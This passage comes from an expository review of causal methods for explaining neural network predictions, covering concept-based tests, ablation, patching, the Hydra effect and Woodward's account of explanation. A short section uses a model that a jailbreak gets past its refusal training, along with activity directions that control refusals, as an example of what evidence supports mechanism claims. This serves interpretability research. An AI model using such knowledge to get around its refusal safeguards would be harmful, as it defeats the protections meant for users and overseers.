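A popular alternative avoids producing altered images. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for the concept inside the network. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect examples with and without the concept, and record the network's activity for each in one layer.
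2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its coefficients give a direction v in the space of possible activities.
3. For each test image, calculate whether a small step along v would raise the logit of the class in question.
4. Report the share of images for which it would.

Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on a network that had to recognize whether the single bar in an image was horizontal or vertical. Each bar was red or green. In one data set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, but the network learned to ignore color. Repainting a bar did not change the prediction, so the Causal Concept Effect of color was 0, but the TCAV score of color was 1.0, the highest possible. When color and orientation were unrelated in the data, both measures were 0.

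For example, a small model might have a layer containing two numbers, h1 for orientation (+1 vertical, −1 horizontal) and h2 for color (+1 green, −1 red), with the logit for "vertical" equal to 4·h1. A simple way to find the direction for green is to subtract the layer's average activity for red bars from its average for green bars.

| | Average for green bars (h1, h2) | Average for red bars (h1, h2) | Direction for green | Share of images whose logit rises |
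|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color unrelated to orientation | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 90% agreement | (0.8, 1) | (−0.8, −1) | (1.6, 2) | 1.0 |

In the second row, green bars are mostly vertical, so the direction for green also points toward vertical. A step along this direction raises the logit for every image, even though color alone has no effect. A linear classifier would avoid this if it separated the colors using only h2, but it will probably use h1 as well if the layer records color imprecisely.

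TCAV's last two steps measure the effect of a small change in the network's activity. The link between that change and the word "green" is observational because it comes from labeled examples, so the change also reflects whatever else the green examples have in common. The score counts only the sign of the effect on each image, so 1.0 could mean a large effect on every image or a negligible one.

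### Forgetting a concept

Goyal and colleagues approximated the missing images with a variational autoencoder that takes the concept as an input. They warn that the autoencoder can learn the correlations in the data, and might generate a car when the input specifies a bicycle.

Feder and colleagues considered such generation infeasible for text in most cases, so they altered the network's representation of the text instead. They trained a copy of BERT further so that one part learns to predict the concept from the representation while the rest learns to prevent that prediction. Additional training tasks preserve related concepts that the analyst wants to hold constant. The concept's effect is the difference between the output of a classifier using the altered representation and the output of the original classifier.

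CausaLM can estimate the effect of removing a concept, but not of changing it from negative to positive. It also requires training a new classifier on the altered representation, so part of the measured difference may come from the new classifier rather than the concept.

### Human-edited restaurant reviews

Abraham and colleagues went back to altering the texts. They asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and nothing else. For example, a review that praised the lobster and complained about the waiter might now complain about both. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five other workers judged each aspect of each text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority judgment matched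 the intended change.

The table compares human ratings with those from a BERT classifier trained to predict the stars. It shows the average change in each when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in human rating | Change in predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the classifier has captured the real effects. That is fair for food and noise, but the figure for service is 45% too high.

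The data mainly served to test explanation methods, including TCAV, CausaLM and a concept-based Shapley value, by comparing each method's estimated effect with the change the edit produced. As a baseline, the researchers subtracted the model's output for the original review from its output for a different review with the same four aspect labels as the edited one would have. This baseline did best overall, and only two other methods matched the best result on any of the three error measures.

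The result was embarrassing for the field, but the comparison favored the baseline, which used both the intended change and predicted labels for every aspect. TCAV, CausaLM and the Shapley method used neither, so they had to produce the same estimate whether the food got better or worse. TCAV's sensitivities are also on a different scale from changes in the classifier's output, which puts it at a disadvantage on measures that compare magnitudes.

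### From human edits to a known process

Language models soon made the edits much cheaper. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) found that having a language model rewrite each review gave strong explanations. They also improved on the CEBaB baseline by learning which reviews to match, and found that averaging over several matches improved every method they tested.

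Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) questioned this standard in *LIBERTy*, because a human edit shows what a crowdworker thinks the review would have been, which may differ from what the process behind the review would have produced. They built data sets in which they control that process. For each case, equations with random noise set at least eight concepts, such as a job applicant's gender, education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a short description of the author and a template based on real texts or interview questions. To change a concept, the researchers set its new value, let the equations update the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They keep the noise, description and template the same and switch off GPT-4o's random choice of words, so every difference between the two texts comes from the changed concepts.

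They tested explanation methods on five models and three such data sets: applicants' personal statements, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about violence at work. "Error" in the table is the distance from the true effect, and "order" is how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on an output.

| Method | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Text rewritten by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
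| Match on predicted concepts, as in the CEBaB baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Rewriting beat matching on CEBaB, but here it ordered the effects about as well as guessing would. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human editors well and CEBaB used human edits as its standard.

The new standard is also biased. Matching picks its texts from a collection that GPT-4o wrote by the same process, which gives it an advantage over a method that has to edit one text without seeing the equations. Still, the comparison shows that a method's ranking can depend on which process is treated as the true one.

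The process also determines what an effect includes. In the data set of personal statements, gender affects the quality label only through concepts such as education and work experience. A model that didn't use gender could therefore still change its prediction when the researchers changed gender, because the new text might also describe a different education. Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions changed less under such interventions than the label did (0.208 against 0.369 for gender, summing the absolute changes in probability), and suspect that its developers trained it to be less sensitive to demographic concepts. These figures alone don't separate the effect of gender itself on GPT-4o's predictions from the effect of education.

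### Make-up and the features it changes

Bjøru and colleagues calculated such an effect both with and without the related changes. They used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "pointy nose", and a classifier that predicts whether a photograph is labelled "attractive". Their framework combines this classifier with a causal model of the concepts and an image generator that redraws a photograph to fit a new list of concepts.

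They measure an effect by the probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that setting a concept to a new value would change the prediction to a certain answer, among cases that currently have neither that value nor that answer. For young women without make-up whom the classifier labeled unattractive, adding make-up gave these results:

| Treatment of the other concepts | Probability of a change to "attractive" |
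|---|---|
| Make-up can alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows | 0.410 |
| All other concepts stay the same | 0.353 |

The gap is plausible, since make-up can make a nose look more pointed, and giving such women a pointy nose changed the prediction in 35% of cases. But the figure of 0.410 depends on equations the researchers chose, and the causal graph and the data allow anything from 0.401 to 0.442. The graph is uncertain too, because it came from correlations in the data and a language model's answers about which concept causes which. If make-up and pointy noses go together only because of how photographers light and pose their subjects, 0.353 is the better answer.

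The framework's results also differ from TCAV's. For women labeled unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, the highest of any change, but drawing them in changed the prediction only 3.4% of the time. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV picked up correlated concepts, as it did with the colored bars. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that TCAV counts every image whose logit would rise at all, while the framework's measure counts only those that cross the threshold.

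### Editing an image by degrees

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, extend the Causal Concept Effect to changes of degree. They give an image-editing model an instruction such as darkening a dog's fur, and raise the strength with which it follows the instruction step by step. They run the classifier on every image in the series and average the absolute rate of change of its output:

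$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\nabla_x f(I_x)\right|$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of steps and I_x is the image at step x. The method uses many steps because an effect can reverse. If a young person's hair changes from brown to gray to white, an age classifier might predict a higher age at first and a lower one at the end, because some young people dye their hair platinum blond. Comparing only brown with white could give a difference near 0.

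The researchers trained one classifier on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened the fur of a light dog, both biased classifiers switched their answers and the ordinary one did not. Yet the scores were almost the same (0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers, 0.0099 for the ordinary one), so the plot of the outputs was more informative here than the score. Averaged over all the pictures of dark cats, the scores separated the classifiers better (0.0047 and 0.0031 against 0.0015).

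Penzel and Denzler also report that their score predicts better than several attribution methods whether an edit will change the classifier's answer. For the classifier trained on dark cats, the score's accuracy is 84%, compared with at most 68% for the attribution methods. This advantage is unsurprising, because Penzel and Denzler calculate the score from the classifier's outputs during that same edit.

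Their skin cancer test used a more clearly defined intervention. Some photographs of harmless moles contain colorful patches, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a mole is harmless. The researchers pasted patches into photographs of melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, and gradually made the patches more opaque. A classifier trained on data with this bias changed its prediction from melanoma to harmless, while the output of one trained without patches barely changed. Darkening fur is less clearly defined than adding a patch, because the result of each step depends on the editing model, and equal increases in the strength of the instruction may not darken the fur by equal amounts.

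### Edits that change something else

An editing tool may also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with reward models, which score a language model's responses and guide its training. They took a set of film reviews and added typos to 30% of the words in those that began with a vowel. Then they asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel and leave everything else alone. GPT-4o also corrected the typos.

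| Version of one review | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues instead compare the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, and get the correct answer of 0. Their method, RATE, averages this difference over many texts. In the experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near 0 however many typos they added, while the error from comparing the original with a single rewrite grew.

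Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the concept's effect. For real reward models, just comparing long responses with short ones gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues therefore suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

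The framework of Bjøru and colleagues would benefit from a similar check. They acknowledge that their generator represents age only as "young" or "old", so when it redraws someone of about 50 with a different nose, it may also make them look younger, and the effect of looking younger is then attributed to the nose. Drawing stubble on women whom the classifier had labeled unattractive changed the prediction to "attractive" in 13.9% of cases, which is odd enough to suggest some effect of this kind. Counting how many predictions change when each photograph is redrawn with the same concepts would show how large this effect is.

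Rewriting twice cannot cancel an unwanted change that depends on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose GPT-4o lengthens a response when asked to make it more helpful and shortens it when asked to make it less helpful. If the extra length adds 0.5 to the reward and the rest of the change adds 1, RATE's estimate is 1.5. That estimate is wrong only if the additional detail is not part of being helpful, which cannot be determined by calculation.

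### Who decides what counts as the concept

Reber and colleagues accept that judging a rewrite is ultimately subjective. They note that asking for a "more helpful" response changes a different attribute than asking for one that is more helpful because it provides "additional relevant information or clarification". They read samples of the rewrites and adjust the instruction until the results look right. Bjøru and colleagues also checked their generated images by eye.

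CEBaB's panels of five are a stricter check, but they judged only the four aspects and the overall rating. They could confirm that an edit made the food sound worse without changing how the service sounded. They did not judge whether the edit also made the review longer or angrier, and either change can affect a classifier's output.

Researchers can best answer the objection that a concept's causal effect is only an opinion about words by publishing the editing procedure and limiting their claim to it. Instead of claiming that "politeness raises the logit by 0.4", which is open to endless dispute, they can report that rewriting these 500 letters with this instruction and this version of the language model raised the logit by 0.4 on average. That claim describes an intervention they carried out, and anyone with the same tools can repeat it. If they also publish the letters, the rewrites and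 the judges' verdicts, a critic who thinks the instruction produced flattery instead of politeness can read a hundred pairs, write a better instruction and measure again.

The narrower claim, that the model reacts to one way of rewriting letters, is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether it penalizes women. But the regulator can ask for several procedures, such as changing only the name and pronouns, or having a language model rewrite the letter as a woman might have written it. If they all lower the logit by about the same amount, the broader claim becomes more credible. If changing the name and pronouns has no effect but the full rewrite lowers the logit by 1, the model is reacting to something in the rewritten prose, and the regulator has to decide whether that counts as penalizing women.

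## Interventions on a network's internal components

If rewriting a letter lowers its logit by 1, the bank's engineers will want to know which parts of the network cause the drop. They can record and overwrite any number the network computes on the way to its answer, so both readings of importance apply inside the network too. The engineers can use observational evidence to learn when a component is active and what they can infer from its activity, and interventional evidence to learn how a logit changes when they alter that activity.

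Most language models are transformers, which stack two kinds of layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads and moves information between positions in the text, while an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the last step of the network calculates the logits from that total. A component can be a whole layer, one attention head, a neuron (a single number within a layer) or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a separate network has learned to pick out).

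### Information that the network does not use

The usual observational tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from a component's activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the property, but not that the network uses that information, just as the correlation between income and postcode did not show that the loan model used income.

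Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give an example from BERT in *Position*, a paper about the evidence needed for claims of this kind. A probe can read a word's part of speech from BERT's activity with over 97% accuracy, but high accuracy does not show how much BERT relies on a property. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well probes could read a property and how important it was to BERT's predictions. The probe's accuracy may not even reflect what BERT has learned, because Hewitt and Liang found that similar probes could also learn randomly assigned labels.

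### Ablation and patching

To find out whether the network uses a component, researchers have to change it. Ablation measures the effect of losing what the component contributes on a given input:

1. Run the network on the input and record the logit.
2. Run it again on the same input, but overwrite the component's activity with a value that carries no information about this input.
3. Let the later layers calculate as usual from the overwritten value.
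4. Subtract the first logit from the second.

The average of these differences over many inputs is a mean logit change, with the component's activity as the feature.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on a second input. In a common test, the language model GPT-2 small finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The model correctly answers "John". If John gives the apple instead, the right answer is "Mary". Researchers run the model on the second sentence, save the activity of one attention head, and copy it into a run on the first sentence. Suppose the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" is 3 for the first sentence, −3 for the second, and 1 for the first sentence with the copied activity. The patch then moves the difference by 2 out of 6, a third of the way to its value on the second sentence.

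Copying the head's activity from the second sentence into the first tests whether its original activity is necessary for the answer "John", while copying the other way tests whether that activity is sufficient. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers often show only that a component is sufficient and then describe it as "the" mechanism. The applicant with a passport and a driving license shows why this is a mistake, since either document was enough and neither was necessary.

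### What to put in a component's place

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value, as it did for the number of bank accounts. Suppose a component's activity is 1 for half the prompts and 3 for the other half, and the logit is the square of that activity. The logit is then 1 or 9, and averages 5.

| Replacement | Logit after ablation | Mean change in logit | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
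| Zero | 0 | −5 | 41 |
| The mean, 2 | 4 | −1 | 17 |
| The value from a random prompt | 1 or 9 | 0 | 32 |
| The best constant, √5 | 5 | 0 | 16 |

The component completely determines the logit, but the mean logit change is 0 in the last two rows because positive and negative changes cancel. Averaging the squared change or a loss instead avoids the cancellation.

The last row is a simple case of optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They choose the constant that keeps the network's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, averaged over the prompts of a task. They argue that an ablation can do damage through deletion, which removes information about the current prompt, and through spoofing, which adds false information. Spoofing can make the later layers process the prompt as a different one, or give them a combination of activity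 that never occurred in training. That combination is the internal counterpart of an impossible input, like a person who is both never married and a husband. An ablation is supposed to measure the effect of deletion, and the best constant minimizes spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the task with the two names. One method replaces a component's activity with its activity on a neutral version of the same sentence, which has other names. This method is unlikely to produce strange activity, but someone has to write the neutral sentences for each new task.

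| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with the neutral-sentence method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a neutral sentence | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation did to a typical component came from the inserted zero value rather than from the missing information. Results based on zero ablation alone therefore deserve some suspicion.

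However, the best constant can still supply whatever all the prompts in the task have in common. If a head does exactly the same thing for every sentence in the names task, such as signaling that the next word is a name, the best constant is its usual activity. Optimal ablation would give this head an importance of 0, even if the network could not do the task without it, and so would mean and random replacement. Zero ablation can detect such a head, but it may cause strange activity in the later layers.

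### Routing statistics and the effect of removing an expert

Ablating every component of a large network takes many runs, so engineers often use statistics that they can collect by watching the network work. One application is pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing parts that seem unimportant. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or word fragment). The combined output of the chosen experts for a token x is

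$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. A common way to prune such a model is to rank the experts by some statistic, remove the lowest, and train the remaining network a little further.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four such statistics predict the effect of ablating an expert:

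- how often the router picks the expert
- the size of the expert's activity
- its average routing weight when the router picks it
- how much its activity varies, measured by the standard deviation.

They tested each statistic at five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), and sampled 200 positions in a text for each of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. At each position, they took the expert with the highest statistic among those the router had picked, set its output to zero, and recorded how much the loss rose. They then did the same for the expert with the lowest statistic. The loss is the negative log probability of the token that came next, so this measures an effect on log probability, not on a logit. If a statistic is useful, the first rise should be larger than the second. They expressed the gap as Cohen's d, the mean of the differences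 divided by their standard deviation.

No combination met Engmann and colleagues' criterion, which required two statistical tests to agree after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest d was 0.222. The abstract on the conference website gives an upper limit of 0.17, but the tables in the full paper contradict it. As a control, they ranked the experts by their routing weights for the token in question instead of by an average over the whole text. This gave a d of 0.231 in the last layer of OLMoE (p = 0.0013), the only result they count as significant.

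They use the control to argue that the experiment was sensitive enough to find an effect if there had been one. But the contrast with the other results is weaker than it looks, because the rule they used to dismiss the combination with a d of 0.222 would also have dismissed the control. They dismissed that combination because the second test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, gave p = 0.036, above the corrected threshold of 0.0025. For the control, the second test gave p = 0.019, also above its corrected threshold of 0.01.

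The 60 results do show some pattern. For the size of an expert's activity, d was positive in 14 of 15 combinations and averaged about 0.065. If the differences were normally distributed, the more active expert would matter more at about 53% of positions. This effect is too small to help choose between two experts at a given token, but it may not be zero.

Pruning can nevertheless succeed, and another of their experiments suggests why. They removed the experts with the highest routing weights from one layer of OLMoE at a time. In each of the five earlier layers they tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by no more than 0.083, which corresponds to a drop of about 8% in the probability of the correct token (as a geometric mean). In the last layer, the average loss rose by 0.431, a 35% drop in probability. The median rise there was still below 0.02, but a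 minority of tokens raised the average, and at least 5% of all tokens lost more than nine tenths of their probability. Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning works in these models because almost any choice of experts in the earlier layers is harmless, not because the statistics identify the right ones.

This conclusion is plausible for the three models, but the main experiment can't rule out that the first statistic, how often the router picks an expert, is a good guide for pruning. Suppose removing either of two experts raises the loss by 0.05 wherever that expert is active, but one is active for 20% of tokens and the other for 1%. Removing the first raises the average loss by 0.01, and removing the second raises it by only 0.0005, so an engineer should remove the second. The experiment would find no difference between them, because it compared experts only at tokens where both were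 active. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that pruning removes experts everywhere at once, and that their results do not show that pruning by this statistic fails.

A single expert can still matter. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes knocking out one expert in a different model as it completed "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". This lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%, a drop of about 1.5 in log odds. It was the largest of the reported effects, so it doesn't show how much a typical expert matters.

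### Scaling learned features

Researchers can also change the strength of a component's activity instead of replacing it. The experiments by Cho and colleagues, in which suppressing features had a larger effect than amplifying them, used features from transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer as a sum of many patterns, of which only a few are active at once. To scale a feature, Cho and colleagues add the corresponding change to the output of the real MLP layer. At a strength of −1, a feature that supports the chosen text drops to zero, and at +1 its activity doubles. (Features that count against the text change in the opposite direction.)

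They wanted to measure the effect on a whole continuation, the text that follows a prompt. For a continuation with tokens y₁ to y_T, they calculate

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\ell_{y_t}-\bar{\ell}_t\bigr)$$

where ℓ with the subscript yₜ is the logit of the token at position t and the second term is the average logit of the whole vocabulary there. The change in this number when the features are scaled is the mean change in the centered logit.

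In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B produced 500 answers to each ambiguous question. Cho and colleagues grouped the answers by both meaning and the features that contributed to them. They took the five or ten features that contributed most to one representative answer, scaled them, and added up the changes for a sample of answers in the same group. The table compares the results with two alternatives, for one setting of the grouping method.

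| Source of the features | Strength −1 | Strength −0.5 | Strength +0.5 | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative answer | −1.80 | −0.63 | +0.49 | +0.63 |
| Random answer from the same group | −1.13 | −0.45 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Representative answer, grouped by meaning alone | −0.38 | +0.06 | −0.05 | −0.51 |

In the last row, strong changes in either direction lower the logits, which looks more like general disruption than control. In the first row, the logits rise and fall with the strength of the features, but only loosely. Across all settings, the correlation between strength and change was between 0.20 and 0.39.

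The method also had an advantage over grouping by meaning. Cho and colleagues measured each feature's contribution as its activity times the slope of the logit with respect to that activity, which approximates the effect of scaling the feature. Answers in the same group were therefore partly selected to respond alike to the same scaling. The experiment is still informative, because a slope predicts only the effects of small changes, and the experiment set features to zero or doubled their activity.

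Averaging an effect over the tokens of a continuation can hide where it occurs. If an answer has ten tokens and only the first token of a person's name changes, gaining 3, the mean change is 0.3, the same as if every token had gained 0.3. The name may be the only part that distinguishes one answer from another, so the changes at individual tokens are worth reporting as well.

### The Hydra effect

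A change in the final logit can also understate what a component normally does, because other components may compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output for other prompts. They measured the centered logit of the intact model's most likely token.

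"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) compares how much a layer directly adds to the logit of a language model's most likely token with how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated. McGrath et al. expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers would lose useful information too. The drop was usually smaller. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this compensation after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and do so less after the ablation.

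The following figures are invented, but they match the overall result for the middle layers, where the two responses restored about 70% of the loss.

| Contribution to the logit | Intact network | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 2.0 | 0 |
| A later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Late MLP layers | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.9 |

An engineer who saw only the totals would estimate the layer's effect at 0.6, although it had contributed 2. The later attention layer makes most of its compensating contribution only when the earlier layer is missing, whereas in the passport and driving license example, both documents were present from the start and the model's formula capped their joint effect.

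In causal terms, 0.6 is the size of the total effect, in which the later layers recalculate their outputs from the altered activity. The contribution of 2 is the size of the direct effect. To measure it by intervention, one changes the layer's output while holding every later layer at its original output:

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z',\, M = m(u))) - Y(u)$$

Here u is the prompt, Z is the component, M is the set of all other components, and m(u) gives their normal values on this prompt. The difference is the same as in the loan example, where the software either recalculated the debt-to-income ratio from a new income entry or held it fixed.

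Compensation is therefore a reason to report more than one intervention rather than go back to observation. The total effect is useful for predicting what deleting the layer would do, and the direct effect for finding what the layer itself added to this answer. But the direct effect is not the layer's real importance either, since early layers in Chinchilla had almost no direct effect and a large total effect. Nearly everything they did reached the logits through later layers. Measuring a direct effect also requires a combination of activity that the network would never produce by itself, because the later layers would normally have responded to the change.

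It is unclear why the network compensates, since it never loses a layer in normal use. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads take over from one another in GPT-2 small and suspected dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components and so favor networks that can compensate, but they describe this as conjecture.

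A small effect on its own is not evidence of compensation. The early layers of OLMoE lost seven of their eight active experts with little effect, but those experts may have contributed little. Removing one expert changed a layer's output about 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first. Engmann and colleagues recorded only the final loss when they removed seven experts, so they could not tell how much the later layers compensated.

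One way to avoid compensation is to replace all but a few chosen components, including any that might compensate. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note that a complete account would require testing every possible set of components, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n components. Their method instead learns a single ranking of the components. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves the k highest-ranked components mostly unchanged, patches the rest with activity from another prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer.

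The method came first on a public benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures the difference between the logits of two answers when the network keeps only its highest-ranked parts, on a scale where the intact network scores 1. A score of 5.6 means the reduced networks favored the right answer far more strongly than the intact one did. This could happen if the ranking leaves out parts that normally count against the answer, like Chinchilla's late MLP layers. A set of components that exaggerates an answer does not faithfully show how the network produced it. Arora and colleagues recognize that scores above 1 are a problem and add a second measure, which records only whether the right answer still has the higher logit.

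### Claims about a single run

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about components by the evidence they need, using the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its training.

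| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activity | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
| For one successful jailbreak, different activity would have led to a refusal | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The change would do the same for other prompts |

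They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. A language model did the initial classification, and the result depends on how ordinary verbs are interpreted. They sometimes treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, for example, and many researchers who use the word would probably disagree. The classification is still a useful warning about phrases such as "the circuit for refusal".

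Their more surprising claim is that counterfactuals "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They illustrate Pearl's three-step method for answering counterfactual questions with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask how the model would have completed the prompt if its fifth layer had had the activity that "The Colosseum is in" produces there.

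1. Abduction: infer the hidden circumstances that led to the observed result.
2. Action: set the fifth layer to the other activity.
3. Prediction: work out the new result, with the hidden circumstances unchanged.

For a patient, the first step is the hard one, because the relevant circumstances may include unmeasured genes. Joshi and colleagues say that patching performs only the second step because it lacks the causal model that the other two require.

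McGrath and colleagues observe that researchers know a network's causal structure with complete certainty, down to the individual parameter, and that the prompt determines all of its activity. Researchers who have the prompt and the parameters therefore have no hidden circumstances to infer. They can run the network again on the same prompt, patch the fifth layer and read the answer. If it is "Rome", the network would have answered "Rome" in the original run had that layer been patched. When the software chooses words at random, the researchers also need to save and reuse the random numbers.

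Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching coincides with a counterfactual as open. It always does when the change to the network's activity is fully specified and the network has no hidden randomness. One of their examples of a claim that needs counterfactual evidence is that a component was necessary for the answer to one particular prompt. Engineers can check this with one more run, replacing the component's activity with another value. The result depends on that value, since the answer might change with zero and stay the same with the mean, but engineers can run both.

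Their claim is much stronger when the counterfactual is about a concept. "If the model had not represented the request as harmless, it would have refused" does not specify any numbers to overwrite, so the engineers would first have to find the activity that represents harmlessness, and different methods may find different candidates. As Joshi and colleagues explain, several sets of learned features can reproduce a layer's activity about equally well, and a direction that reliably controls refusals may also carry other concepts, such as politeness. Rerunning the network shows exactly how each candidate affects the answer, but not which one represents harmlessness. Controlled supervision helps with this, for example by using texts whose concepts the researchers set themselves, as Toker and colleagues did with their job applicants.

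## Whether an explanation is a claim about interventions

Engineers can alter a network, rerun it, and measure exactly how a logit changes, and still disagree about what explains the answer. They disagree partly because they confuse the alteration, its effect, and the explanation someone gives to a person.

Suppose the loan model that ignores income rejects an applicant from postcode group 0. Overwriting the postcode entry is an alteration, and its effect is to raise the logit from −1 to +1. The explanation might be "The bank rejected you because of your postcode." Each of these can occur without the others. An engineer can overwrite the entry without looking at the logit. Anyone who has read the formula −1 + 2·X1 can explain the rejection correctly without altering anything, because the formula shows what the logit would have been with a different postcode.

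An explanation is plausibly a claim about what an intervention would do, whether or not anyone carries it out, but it is not itself an intervention.

### Woodward's account

The argument for this view has three premises:

1. To explain a model's output is to state what the output depended on.
2. The output's dependence on the inputs is causal.
3. To claim that one thing causally depends on another is to claim that some intervention on the second would change the first.

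If all three are true, anyone who explains an output is making a claim about interventions.

The last premise comes from the philosopher James Woodward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes his account as holding that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention that changed C would change E or the probabilities of its values. Hitchcock and Woodward add that the intervention must not affect E except through C, a condition researchers try to meet in controlled experiments.

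Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. One example is the strength of the electric field near a long, straight wire,

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Someone who knows this equation can work out the field for twice the charge or half the distance, so charge and distance explain the field. The color of the wire does not, because repainting the wire would leave the field as it was. For the same reason, a man's birth control pills do not explain why he is not pregnant.

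Such explanations hold over a limited range. A spring's force, for example, stops being proportional to its extension when the spring is stretched too far. Some explanations can also be used to answer more questions than others. Newton's law of gravitation explains a falling body more deeply than Galileo's law does, because it also shows how the body would fall if the Earth had a different mass.

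Woodward (2015) defends the account as a contribution to methodology, not as a theory of what causation ultimately is. This makes the premise easier to accept here, because it doesn't have to capture everything people mean by "cause" if claims about interventions are the ones worth making. Engineers can often test such claims about a model in seconds.

### Explanations that report evidence

One objection to the argument is that some explanations only report what evidence was available. Suppose a colleague guesses that an applicant's logit is 0.8, and we ask why. "Because I knew that her income was high" is a good answer, even if the model ignores income. But this answer explains the guess rather than the logit, and it fits Woodward's account, since telling the colleague that the income was low would have changed the guess. The observational reading can likewise be understood as measuring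 the effect of an intervention on what an ideal guesser knows.

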